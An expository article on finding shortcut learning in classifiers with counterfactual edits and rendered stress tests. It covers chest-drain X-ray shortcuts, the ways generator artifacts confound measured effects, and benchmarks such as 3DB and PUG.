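# Generated Counterfactuals and Synthetic Stress Tests for Finding Hidden Shortcuts in Machine Learning Models

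## What shortcuts are and how generated inputs test for them

A machine learning classifier computes a label from an input, for example a disease from an X-ray or a decision from a loan application. Developers train it on labeled examples, and training strengthens any pattern that predicts the labels. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but that the developers did not mean the model to use. Researchers also call shortcuts spurious correlations, and they call relying on them "Clever Hans" behavior, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was responding to the questioners' faces. One family of tests looks for shortcuts by generating inputs that differ in a single attribute and checking whether the model's prediction changes.

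The best-documented medical case involves pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows on later X-rays, so a model can score well at detecting collapsed lungs by detecting the tube. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a common classifier on a test set in which 80% of the collapsed lungs came with a drain. They measured AUC, the chance that a random positive image scores higher than a random negative one, for which guessing gives 0.5. The classifier's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. Patients without a drain have not been treated yet, so the model did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found a similar gap, 0.85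 against 0.77, on a second X-ray collection. The drain remains a standard test case, and *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used training sets assembled so that 75% of the collapsed lungs had one.

Text contains such cues too. Suppose a language model acting as a loan officer receives an application that mentions the applicant's income, debts and religion. The lender wants a decision based on the finances, but *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) showed that one sentence about religion can affect the decision made by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. This example fits the definition of a shortcut a little loosely, because a general-purpose language model did not learn lending from labeled loan files. The link between religion and approval presumably comes from its much broader training, where it is hard to trace.

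Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation between an input feature and the target as spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut appears when the model bases its decision on such a correlation. A lake in the background is a spurious cue if the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their appearance, but it is the relevant feature if the task is to classify birds by habitat. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, as with waterbirds and water, while others arise in data collection, for instance when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. A larger sample might weaken the correlation with the signature, but it would still show most waterbirds on water.

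### Why a held-out test misses shortcuts

Developers usually check a model on held-out data, examples that they set aside before training. Because these come from the same source as the training data, they contain the same shortcuts. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated the problem with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify the images by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or by position. The held-out images had the same layout, so accuracy on them could not show which rule the network used. It had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance on images where position no longer indicated the answer.

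The general condition is underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data but may behave differently on other data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices made in training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, but on heavily pixelated photographs the standard deviation was 2.4 points. They found the same pattern with copies of BERT, a language model. When trained to rate the similarity of sentences, the copies agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But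 the correlation between a copy's gender associations for professions and the real share of women in them ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Those models are now old, but Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, still treat underspecification as a central obstacle to judging medical classifiers before hospitals use them. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, conclude that, without further assumptions, a held-out score cannot identify which model will do well on different data.

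Some shortcuts have causes other than underspecification. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they consider cancerous, and that judgment may rest on information the photograph lacks. When it does, the most accurate model has to use the ink. D'Amour and colleagues treat this as a structural conflict between accuracy and the intended solution. When the image alone would suffice, the random seed used in training may determine which cue a model uses. A test result then applies only to the copy tested, because retraining on identical data can produce a copy with a different shortcut.

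### The basic probe

A more direct check is to change the input. The tester takes an X-ray with a drain, produces a version without it, runs the target model (the model under test) on both, and compares the predictions. The altered version is a counterfactual input, meant to differ from the original in only one attribute. If that attribute has no bearing on the right answer, the prediction should not change. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) also did the reverse, removing the collapsed lung and leaving the drain in place, so that a sound model would have to change its answer.

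Two measures summarize the outcome over N pairs of inputs. Write x for an original, x′ for its counterfactual, and s for the score, such as the probability of approval, that the target model assigns:

- Flip rate = (number of pairs on which the decisions for x and x′ differ) / N
- Average change in score = (sum over all pairs of s(x′) − s(x)) / N

The flip rate and the average change can disagree. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that the flip rate misses a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.85, because the yes/no decision stays the same. The average change can miss flips in opposite directions. If a sentence about religion turns ten rejections into approvals and ten approvals into rejections among 100 applications, the flip rate is 20% but the approval rate does not change. Arcuschin and colleagues report the difference in approval rates between the two versions,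 which is the average change when approval is scored as 1 and rejection as 0. This difference shows the direction of an effect but hides effects that cancel.

The definition of a flip also varies between papers. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two patients for a scarce treatment and counted a flip only when the probability crossed 0.5 toward one particular patient. They chose their sample size to estimate the average shift, because estimating the flip rate precisely would have required too many runs to be practical. Some flips may also be noise, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency-room triage, therefore ran 500 patient descriptions twice without changing anything.

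### Subgroups and adversarial examples

Comparing naturally occurring subgroups takes less work than generating new inputs. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues obtained their figures this way, by sorting real X-rays according to whether they showed a drain and comparing the model's performance on the two groups. But the groups contain different patients, who may also differ in age, severity of disease or the machine that scanned them. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, argue that such a performance gap can suggest a shortcut but cannot confirm one. The gap can also point to the wrong attribute. Earlier studies had found that collapsed-lung classifiers performed unequally on men and women, but *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that the difference was no longer statistically significant once the data were balanced for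 drains. Counterfactual inputs avoid the problem of differences between patients by comparing each patient's image with an edited copy of itself, provided that the edit changes only the attribute being tested.

An adversarial example is also an altered input, usually found by searching for the x′ nearest to x that the model assigns to some other class y′. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) shows that the same optimization problem defines a "counterfactual explanation", an altered input that shows a user what would have changed the model's output. The adversarial solution is typically a pattern of pixel changes too faint for a person to notice. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, separates the two by their relation to the true label and by how strictly x′ must stay near x. For instance, an adversarial example has to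 be misclassified, while a counterfactual explanation may show a case that does belong in the other class. Weng and colleagues add that a counterfactual image should look realistic and preserve the meaning of the original. The difference matters for finding shortcuts because a hospital can check its own data for the presence of a drain, but not for a faint pixel pattern.

### Four kinds of generator

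A rendering engine, the software behind video games and animated films, computes a picture from a description of a scene: the shapes and materials of the objects, the lights and the position of the camera. For each pixel, it calculates which surface is in view and how much light that surface sends toward the camera. The tester changes one entry in the description, such as the angle of a chair, and renders the scene again. Every other entry stays the same, although shadows and reflections shift with the chair as they would in a real room. The drawbacks are that somebody has to model every object beforehand and that the results can look unlike photographs.

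A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns to make images from a collection of real ones. One neural network turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a second tries to tell generated images from real ones. The two are trained against each other until the generated images are hard to spot. The numbers act as coordinates in what is called the latent space. Nearby coordinates give similar images, so a tester who finds a direction along which faces grow older can age any generated face by moving its coordinates in that direction. Such directions often change other features too. If older people in the training photographs wear glasses more often, aging a face may also add glasses. To edit a real photograph, the tester must first search for coordinates that reproduce it, and the reproduction is only approximate. A related kind of generator, the variational autoencoder, includes a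 network that infers the coordinates from the image. Stammel and colleagues use one to redraw an X-ray as if it came from another scanner, and reuse the inferred coordinates to keep the patient's anatomy the same.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, a program mixes a real image x₀ with random noise ε according to

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 toward 0 as the step number t rises, and a neural network learns to estimate ε from the mixture. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise over many steps, while a text description supplied to the network steers the result. This is text-to-image generation. To edit an existing image, the tester can add noise to it only part of the way and then denoise it toward a different description, often with a mask that confines the change to one region. Without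 the right masks, as Pérez-García and colleagues warn, an instruction to remove a collapsed lung might remove the drain as well, because the two so often appear together in the images the generator learned from.

A language model can follow an instruction to edit a text, such as to mention the applicant's religion and leave the rest alone. Simple edits do not need one. *EQUITRIAGE* swapped the gender terms and the first name, kept the complaint, vital signs and medical history, and left out conditions such as pregnancy for which the swap would make no clinical sense. A language model is useful when an attribute has no fixed wording, as with the formality of a letter. Arcuschin and colleagues use one to write two versions of each application, one that promotes the attribute and one that removes it. A language model acting as judge screens out attributes whose variations introduce other changes,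 but it still misses odd combinations, such as an applicant with a Hispanic-coded name and a Hindu affiliation. Comparing the texts shows every altered word but not its connotations. For example, a new first name can also suggest an age or a social class.

### Who chooses the edit

Any of these generators can change an attribute that the tester names in advance. Stammel and colleagues name scanner type and recorded sex, while Weng and colleagues name attributes including pacemakers and drains. The generator makes the edit without using the target model's response, so the prediction may or may not change, and either result is informative. If predictions flip no more often than they do on unchanged inputs, that is some evidence that the model does not depend on the attribute, at least for inputs like those tested. The test gives no evidence about attributes that the tester did not name.

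The other strategy lets the target model's own response select the edit. DiME, an earlier diffusion method that Weng and colleagues build on, shows the mechanics. At each denoising step, a program computes a gradient, the direction of change in the pixels, as a weighted sum of three terms:

λ_c∇L_c + λ₁∇L₁ + λ_p∇L_perc

L_c is large while the classifier still favors the old label, L₁ measures the pixel difference from the original image, and L_perc measures the difference between a neural network's representations of the two images. The weights λ set the balance among these terms. The program then moves the image against this gradient, which pushes it toward the new label while keeping it close to the original. Every successful run changes the classifier's label by design, but the visible change that caused the flip may reveal something new, and a person has to look at the images to identify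 it.

The same tools can serve either strategy. Weng and colleagues steer their generator with a separate classifier that detects the drain, and run the suspect disease classifier only on the finished image, so this is a named edit. The edits in the loan experiments of Arcuschin and colleagues are also named, but by a language model, which reads a sample of applications and proposes attributes that might matter, without access to the target model's answers.

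Model-selected edits can reveal a cue that no one thought to list. They are also more prone to the adversarial problem, because a generator guided by the classifier's response may find a pattern that changes the classifier's output but means nothing to the person who has to name it.

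## What a changed prediction does and does not prove

If a classifier labels a photograph "waterbird" and an edited copy "landbird", some difference between the two images changed the prediction. The tester usually wants to draw a narrower conclusion, such as that the classifier relies on the background, and must then rule out every other difference as the cause.

### The parts of a measured effect

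Let f(x) be the target model's score on input x (the s of the earlier formulas) and let a be the attribute's value in x, such as a lake background. G(x, a′) is the image the generator returns when the tester asks for another value a′, such as a forest. In this notation, the average change in score over N inputs is

Measured effect = (1/N) Σ [f(G(x, a′)) − f(x)]

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the quantity that such an average should estimate. For a concept C that an image I either contains (1) or lacks (0), the effect is

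CaCE(C, f) = E_g[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where E_g is an average over images from some process g, and do(C = 1) means that somebody puts the concept into the image, as opposed to collecting images that already have it. In one demonstration, they trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Recoloring a bar did not change the network's predictions, so the effect of color was zero. TCAV, an explanation method based on correlation, nevertheless gave color a score of 1.0, its maximum. A biased training set therefore does not guarantee a shortcut, and a method that never changes the input may report one that is not there.

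A program can recolor a bar exactly. Photographs need a generator, and the generator adds errors of its own. Imagine two images that the tester does not have. One is x\*, a perfect counterfactual in which only the attribute differs. The other is x°, which contains every change of content the generator made, intended or not, but no trace of the generation process. Then

f(G(x, a′)) − f(x) = [f(x\*) − f(x)] + [f(x°) − f(x\*)] + [f(G(x, a′)) − f(x°)]

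The first bracket is the effect of the attribute, the second of unintended edits, and the third of artifacts. The equation always holds, because x\* and x° cancel out, but the tester can compute only the left side. The split depends on the order of the changes. If a model reacts to a longer beak only when the background is a forest, the reaction falls in the second bracket, because the beak changes after the background does.

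Unintended changes can be large. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), a single edit by an older method changed a person's hair color, gender and makeup. Text edits have the same problem. Yang and colleagues call every such edit a compound treatment because it changes the wording along with the attribute.

### Comparing with a reconstruction

The usual remedy for artifacts is to replace the original x with its reconstruction G(x, a), the same image passed through the generator with no attribute changed:

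Controlled effect = (1/N) Σ [f(G(x, a′)) − f(G(x, a))]

Suppose artifacts add r to the score of the reconstruction and r′ to the score of the edited image. The controlled effect is then the attribute's effect, plus the effect of unintended edits, plus the average of r′ − r. If the generator smooths both images slightly and the model reacts equally to the smoothing in each, r′ − r is zero and the artifacts cancel. Unintended edits do not cancel, because the reconstruction does not contain them. For example, a generator might lengthen the beak whenever it draws a forest but not when it reconstructs the original image with a lake.

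*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used this control on eight models that answer questions about images. An editing model removed one object from each photograph, and in the control, the same model was instructed to preserve the content. Removing the object shifted the answers more than the control edit did. However, the control is not a perfect match, because removing an object such as a backpack also requires the editor to generate the scenery behind it. The image with the object removed may therefore contain artifacts that the control image lacks.

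### An invented example

In a hypothetical test, a classifier correctly labels 100 photographs of waterbirds on lakes. A generator replaces each lake with a forest, and the classifier labels 30 of the edited photographs "landbird", a raw flip rate of 30%. The tester then passes the 100 originals through the generator without changing the background. The classifier labels 12 of these reconstructions "landbird", although they still show a waterbird on a lake.

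| | Edited copy: waterbird | Edited copy: landbird | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction: waterbird | 68 | 20 | 88 |
| Reconstruction: landbird | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The share of "landbird" answers rises from 12% to 30%, so the controlled effect is 18 percentage points, plus or minus about 8 at 95% confidence. The flip rate between reconstruction and edited copy is 22%, because it also counts the two photographs that changed away from "landbird". Subtracting one flip rate from another gives the change in the share of "landbird" answers here only because every original had the same label.

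Now suppose the tester inspects the 100 edited photographs and finds that the generator also altered the bird in 40 of them. Among these 40, "landbird" answers rise from 5 to 17, or 30 points. Among the 60 with an intact bird, they rise from 7 to 13, or 10 points. If the background alone would also have had a 10-point effect in the 40 with altered birds, the raw flip rate of 30 points across all 100 photographs breaks down into 10 for the background, 8 for altered birds and 12 for artifacts. An audit that reported only the raw flip rate would then have overstated the shortcut threefold.

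That last step assumes the 60 clean edits are typical, but they may not be, since a generator probably does better on simple scenes. Strict filtering can discard most of the data. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, only 2,841 of 8,000 candidates from one dataset passed the automatic checks.

### Structural causal models

The perfect counterfactual x\* needs a definition, and researchers usually take one from structural causal models. Such a model describes each variable as a function of its direct causes, called parents, and of noise, which covers everything else that affects it. For an image,

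x = g(ε, pa)

where pa stands for the parents, such as scanner type and the patient's sex, and ε for the rest, including the patient's particular anatomy. A counterfactual takes three steps. Abduction infers ε from the observed image and its parents, action changes one or more parents, and prediction computes a new image from the same ε.

Suppose each X-ray is represented by a single number, its brightness. X-rays from an old scanner average 60, those from a new scanner average 80, and one patient's X-ray from the old scanner has a brightness of 75. Abduction gives ε = 75 − 60 = 15 for this patient. The action step switches the scanner to the new one, and the prediction step gives a brightness of 80 + 15 = 95. Stammel and colleagues follow the same steps with a neural network and assume that scanner type and recorded sex do not influence each other.

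Data rarely show which function g is right. Suppose the new scanner reversed each patient's deviation from the average. The same patient would then have a brightness of 80 − 15 = 65. If deviations of each size are equally common above and below the average, both versions of g produce identical collections of X-rays, and we could tell them apart only by scanning the same patient on both machines. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) accept in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* that data alone cannot identify the true model in general.

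Abduction is also imperfect in practice. The inferred ε should contain no information about the parents, because otherwise a parent's old value can leak into the new image. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* by training simple classifiers to predict the parents from ε. For one version of their generator, a classifier recovered the direction of the X-ray beam with an AUC of 0.967, where 0.5 is chance.

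### Composition, effectiveness and reversibility

Without real counterfactuals to compare against, Monteiro and colleagues test whether a generator obeys rules that hold in every causal model:

- Composition: G(x, a) = x. Asking for the value that the image already has should change nothing. The score is the distance between x and the result, after one pass or several.
- Effectiveness: the attribute's value in G(x, a′) should be a′. A separate classifier, called a pseudo-oracle, reads the value from the edited image.
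- Reversibility: G(G(x, a′), a) = x. Changing the attribute and changing it back should restore the original. This applies only if the change loses no information.

Monteiro and colleagues tried the tests on colored handwritten digits. A program that returns every image unchanged scored perfectly on composition and reversibility, but when asked to change the digit, it produced the right one only 10.5% of the time, about the rate of guessing. A generator that ignored the input image and produced a new one scored 97% on effectiveness but had a composition error of 19.0. A variational autoencoder's composition error rose from 6.0 after one pass to 17.4 after ten, so the repeated passes had erased most of the original image's distinctive details.

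Like the reconstruction control, composition compares an image with the generator's unedited reconstruction of it, but it measures the change in the image rather than in the target model's response. A small average pixel difference can still affect a classifier, so *PRISM* (2025), a study of edited medical images, also ran a classifier on the originals and their reconstructions and found almost no change in its outputs. Composition does not measure what happens during an actual edit. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) also calls it ill-defined under guidance, a technique that strengthens the requested attribute during denoising. Testers who use guidance have to decide how much to apply when reconstructing an image.

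Effectiveness depends on the pseudo-oracle, which may have learned a shortcut of its own. When Monteiro and colleagues trained their oracles on data in which color predicted the digit, the digit oracle's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 90.7%, although the ranking of generators hardly changed. Xing and colleagues used six classifiers to check the same edited X-rays for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The share of edits counted as successful ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%, depending on the classifier. The ranking of methods was again stable, so effectiveness seems better suited to comparing generators than to certifying that a particular one works. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* adds that a meaningless pixel pattern can fool both the target model and the oracle.

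Reversibility misses any unintended edit that the reverse edit undoes. If a generator adds glasses when it ages a face and removes them when it makes the face young again, it restores the original image. That generator can pass all three tests if the oracle checks only age. One answer is to run oracles for the other attributes too. When Xing and colleagues changed the beam direction in X-rays, their oracle detected the new direction in 99.6% of images, but the effusion prediction matched the original label in only 72.6%. The effusion oracle also makes mistakes on real X-rays, so it is unclear how much of the mismatch the edits caused. A stricter check, from *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025), is to compare edits made one after another with the same edits made all at once.

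*High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) cites theorems showing that the three properties are necessary and sufficient for counterfactuals in any causal model. A generator that satisfied all three exactly would therefore be consistent with some causal model, but not necessarily with the one that produced the data. For example, both versions of the scanner formula above would satisfy all three properties.

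### Total and direct effects

The decomposition treats every change beyond the attribute as an error, even changes that the attribute causes. Aging turns hair gray, for example, so a realistic picture of the same person at 75 would probably not show the hair of a 25-year-old. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) requires a counterfactual to preserve only the attributes that the changed attribute does not cause. Under that definition, changing the sex of a person in a photograph should also change the beard and the hairline.

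Whether gray hair in an artificially aged portrait is an error depends on what the tester wants to know. The total effect of age includes everything that age changes, such as hair color, while the direct effect holds chosen consequences fixed. Suppose a classifier gives a portrait a 0.30 probability of showing a retired person. If the generator ages the face but keeps the hair brown, the probability is 0.45, and if the hair turns gray as well, it is 0.70. The direct effect with hair held fixed is 0.15 and the total effect is 0.40, so hair accounts for the remaining 0.25. The total effect shows how the classifier would treat this person in old age. Testing whether the classifier relies on hair color requires both effects, or a separate edit to the hair. Measuring the direct effect requires unusual combinations, such as an old face with brown hair, and a classifier may react to the strangeness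 of the picture.

Xing and colleagues built both kinds of edit for X-rays. They assumed that patients with an effusion are less mobile, so hospitals more often X-ray them lying down, which reverses the direction of the beam. One edit added or removed the effusion and kept the direction fixed, while the other let their causal model determine the direction. In the 307 of 1,500 cases where the model changed the direction, the effusion edit succeeded equally often under both methods, 82.7% of the time. They specified the causal links by hand because the data could not establish them.

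A generator follows correlations whatever their cause, so the tester has to make this choice. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), an edit to the attribute "male" kept the hair length but removed makeup, because makeup had the stronger correlation with that attribute in the training data. The tester could count the lost makeup as part of the total effect of sex only by arguing that sex causes the difference, perhaps through social convention. Otherwise, removing the makeup is an unintended edit.

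### Why a null result is weaker

One well-controlled pair with different predictions shows that the model responds to the attribute in at least one case. A test that finds no changed predictions covers only inputs like those tested. Even for these inputs, zero changes in 100 pairs is compatible with a true rate of up to 3% at 95% confidence.

A prediction may also stay the same because the edit failed, so a null result means little without evidence that the attribute changed. Generators face a trade-off between preserving the original image and making the requested change. In an experiment on faces, Monteiro and colleagues kept either all 42 latent variables inferred from the original or only eight of them. Keeping all 42 gave a far more faithful reconstruction, but the requested change to the person's smile succeeded less often (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.848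 against 0.933). *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* describes a generator that left the original features in place when the edit would have given a woman facial hair, a combination that conflicted with its training data. In such a case, the target model's prediction would stay the same only because it received almost the same picture twice.

Even a perfect edit can miss a shortcut if another cue leads the model to the same prediction. Suppose a classifier reports a collapsed lung whenever it detects either a chest drain or the dressing that holds it in place. If an image shows both, removing only one does not change the prediction. An unintended edit can also hide a shortcut by cancelling the effect of changing the attribute.

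### Sensitivity is not yet a fault

A changed prediction does not show whether the model should respond to the attribute. Yang and colleagues say that their method measures only sensitivity, and they note that relying on demographic factors is sometimes appropriate. For example, a patient's sex can change the probability of a disease. An unintended edit can also make the changed prediction correct. If the generator erases the collapsed lung along with the drain, the classifier should change its answer.

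Xing and colleagues planted a shortcut of known strength by training effusion classifiers on ten sets of X-rays in which beam direction predicted the disease increasingly strongly. When they changed the direction with their generator, the share of changed predictions rose from 11% at the weakest setting to 47% at the strongest. As a control, they made slight changes to the original X-rays by flipping, shifting and recoloring them, and the response stayed flat. The control images never passed through the generator, so they cannot show how much of the 11% came from generator artifacts. Artifacts alone are unlikely to explain the rise, because the same generator made the edits at every setting.

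The 11% is also hard to interpret because the weakest setting was supposed to be unbiased, yet 17.9% of the X-rays taken in one direction showed an effusion, against 9.9% in the other. It was therefore reasonable for a classifier to rely slightly on the direction in those data.

A tester needs evidence that the reliance causes errors before calling it harmful. In a related experiment, Xing and colleagues found that with the strongest planted shortcut, a classifier's AUC fell from 0.703 on the originals to 0.531, close to guessing, on copies with the direction changed. The edit was not supposed to alter the disease, so the shortcut seems to have caused the drop. But the AUC also fell at the weakest setting, from 0.841 to 0.748, and damage from the generator may have caused part of that drop. If that damage was similar at both settings, about half of the larger drop reflects the stronger shortcut.

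## Experiments in rendered scenes

A rendering engine can come closer than other generators to x\*, the perfect counterfactual, because the tester writes the description from which the engine computes the picture. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, write that description as

φ = {V, T, B, C, L}

where V is the shape of the object, T its surface texture, B the background, C the camera and L the lighting. The engine R turns φ into an image R(φ), so a new background requires a change only to B. The engine has learned nothing from photographs, so it has no tendency to lengthen a bird's beak whenever it draws a forest. The tester also knows the correct label, having chosen the object. And because both images in a pair come from the same engine, the original already serves as the reconstruction control.

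Changing one scene setting can still affect several visible things. *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* (2026) rendered fixed 3D scenes in different ways and used vision models to score how well each picture matched a text. Moving the camera from overhead to eye level changed one model's score by 168% and several others' scores by 21% to 39%. But moving the camera also changes what a person can see in the picture, so part of the score change may be a correct response.

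Exact control also leaves open whether a model responds to rendered scenes as it does to photographs.

### Unusual poses

Alcorn and colleagues tested Inception-v3, a Google image classifier. It correctly labeled 77.45% of test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. The researchers bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 best, all of objects found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights. The classifier recognized 83.23% of the renders from 36 common viewpoints, so the rendering alone did not prevent recognition. The researchers then placed each object at random positions and angles against a plain gray background. For the median object, the classifier was right only 3.09% of the time.

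That figure does not estimate the error rate on real roads, because the random poses included upside-down buses and objects far from the camera. Correct answers were concentrated among the nearer objects. In a second experiment, the researchers tested individual attributes by starting from 100 correctly classified poses per object and changing one of the six coordinates at a time. The typical failure rate was 42% for sideways shifts, 69% for turns about the vertical axis and 83% for forward or backward tilts. A tilt of about 8 degrees could be enough to cause an error.

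They also let the classifier's response select the pose, by solving

w\* = arg max_w f_t(R(w; φ))

where w holds the six pose coordinates and f_t is the probability of a chosen wrong label. Because the search can adjust only the pose, it cannot produce the faint pixel patterns of ordinary adversarial examples, and a person can describe what it finds.

The likely shortcut is relying on familiar views of objects. People mostly photograph buses upright, so a classifier can succeed on ImageNet without learning what a bus looks like from other angles. Alcorn and colleagues suggest that the errors may come from this bias or from a general fragility to small changes. The classifier also mislabeled real photographs they found of vehicles in odd poses. Retraining AlexNet, an older classifier, on rendered poses cut its error rate from 99.67% to 6.7% on the objects used for retraining, but only from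 99.81% to 89.2% on new objects.

Newer models do better on a related task. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026), more than 300 people and several vision models had to pick out the object whose shape did not match the others. Models trained on multiple views of a scene reached human accuracy. DINOv2-Large, which learned from single images, scored 28.5% on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. The task required matching shapes rather than naming objects, so the result does not show that current classifiers would recognize an overturned bus.

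### 3DB and its case studies

Pose is one attribute among many, and Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built *3DB*, a software library, to test several with the same tools. An experiment has five steps:

1. The tester collects 3D models of objects and environments to put them in.
2. The tester chooses controls, which are operations such as rotating the object, zooming the camera or replacing a texture. Some act on the scene before rendering and others on the finished image.
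3. A search policy selects the combinations of settings to render, for example every point on a grid.
4. Worker computers render the scenes and run the target model on each image.
5. A logging module stores the settings with the predictions, and a dashboard breaks down accuracy by object, environment or control.

Leclerc and colleagues tested ResNet-18, a small ImageNet classifier with 69.8% accuracy, on rendered 3D models from 16 categories. In a test with 20 backgrounds, average accuracy on a gray pier was one-fifth of that in a factory yard. They then rendered a coffee mug in 408 environments. The classifier did best against skies, fields and mountains and worst in buildings and cities, although a classifier that relied on typical surroundings should have done best indoors, where mugs usually are. Accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose, which suggests that clutter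 was the problem.

To test the effect of texture, they covered eight objects with seven animal skins. Accuracy fell by 90% to 95% on images that the classifier had labeled correctly with the original texture, and the new predictions usually matched the skin rather than the shape. The pitcher was an exception, as the classifier most often called it a vase, which has a similar shape.

The pose study led to a more specific shortcut. The researchers mapped accuracy onto the surface of each object and found that the classifier did worse when the inside of the mug was visible. ImageNet's mugs usually contain coffee, so they suspected that the classifier was using the drink as a cue. To test this, they wrote a control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee. The classifier's prediction stayed the same across all mixtures at only 20.7% of viewpoints. It was most likely to predict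 "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, and adding water or milk shifted its predictions toward labels such as "bucket" and "pill bottle".

The mug results need some caution. Even in an easy pose on a white background, the classifier recognized only 13.4% of the mug renders, against 42% of ImageNet's mug photographs. With such low accuracy on this 3D model, the classifier may change its prediction more readily than it would for a typical mug.

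### Rebuilding simulated scenes with real objects

Leclerc and colleagues tested whether simulated failures also occur outside the simulator, using a studio room and a detailed 3D copy of it. They used *3DB* to vary the position and orientation of objects that they had both physically and as 3D models. For each object, they chose five renders that ResNet-18 classified correctly and five that it misclassified. They then recreated each scene in the room, using a phone app that overlaid the render on the camera view, and photographed it. The classifier's success or failure on the photograph matched its result on the render in 85% of cases.

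Because half of the chosen renders were failures, results from a simulator with no predictive value would have agreed with those on the photographs 50% of the time, whatever the classifier's accuracy on the photographs. The 85% agreement is therefore good evidence that the failures were not just artifacts of rendering. However, it comes from one classifier in a room that the researchers had carefully copied, and metal objects such as the hammer and drill matched less often. The test varied only the objects' positions and orientations, so it does not confirm the texture or coffee results. It also started from simulated scenes, so it could not reveal failures that occur only in real ones.

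### The PUG datasets

*3DB* requires testers to collect their own objects and design a search. *PUG* (2023), from Meta and academic partners, instead provides ready-made images rendered in the Unreal Engine, best known for its use in video games. Its PUG: Animals set has 215,040 images covering every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera angles. If a model recognizes an elephant on a road but not the same elephant in a museum, the background must have caused the error.

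PUG: ImageNet covers 151 ImageNet categories and changes one factor at a time. The table gives the accuracy of four of the eleven models tested.

| Model | ImageNet photographs | Varied background | Varied texture | Varied size | Varied light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 29.5 | 27.0 | 35.7 | 13.6 |
| ViT-Large | 85.8 | 34.6 | 42.9 | 46.4 | 8.9 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 42.0 | 40.1 | 52.9 | 19.1 |
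| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 33.0 | 41.1 | 50.6 | 4.3 |

Accuracy on photographs did not predict accuracy on the renders. CLIP ViT-L/14 trailed ResNet-50 by 8.7 points on photographs but beat it on renders that varied background, texture or size. The first column comes from photographs rather than unvaried renders, so some of the drop from that column to the others may reflect the change to computer graphics as well as the varied factors. Comparisons between models on the same renders are safer.

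A third set, PUG: SPAR, tested models that match pictures with captions. Given an image of an animal, a model had to choose between a caption placing it on the left and one placing it on the right. The models scored between 46.7% and 52.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Two years later, *IR3D-Bench* (2025) tested whether newer vision-language models could recover a 3D scene from a picture. They were good at colors and materials, but most scored below 0.3 out of 1 on the relations between objects, including GPT-4o at 0.28. Stronger models have since replaced those tested in both papers.

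### Simulated roads and real ones

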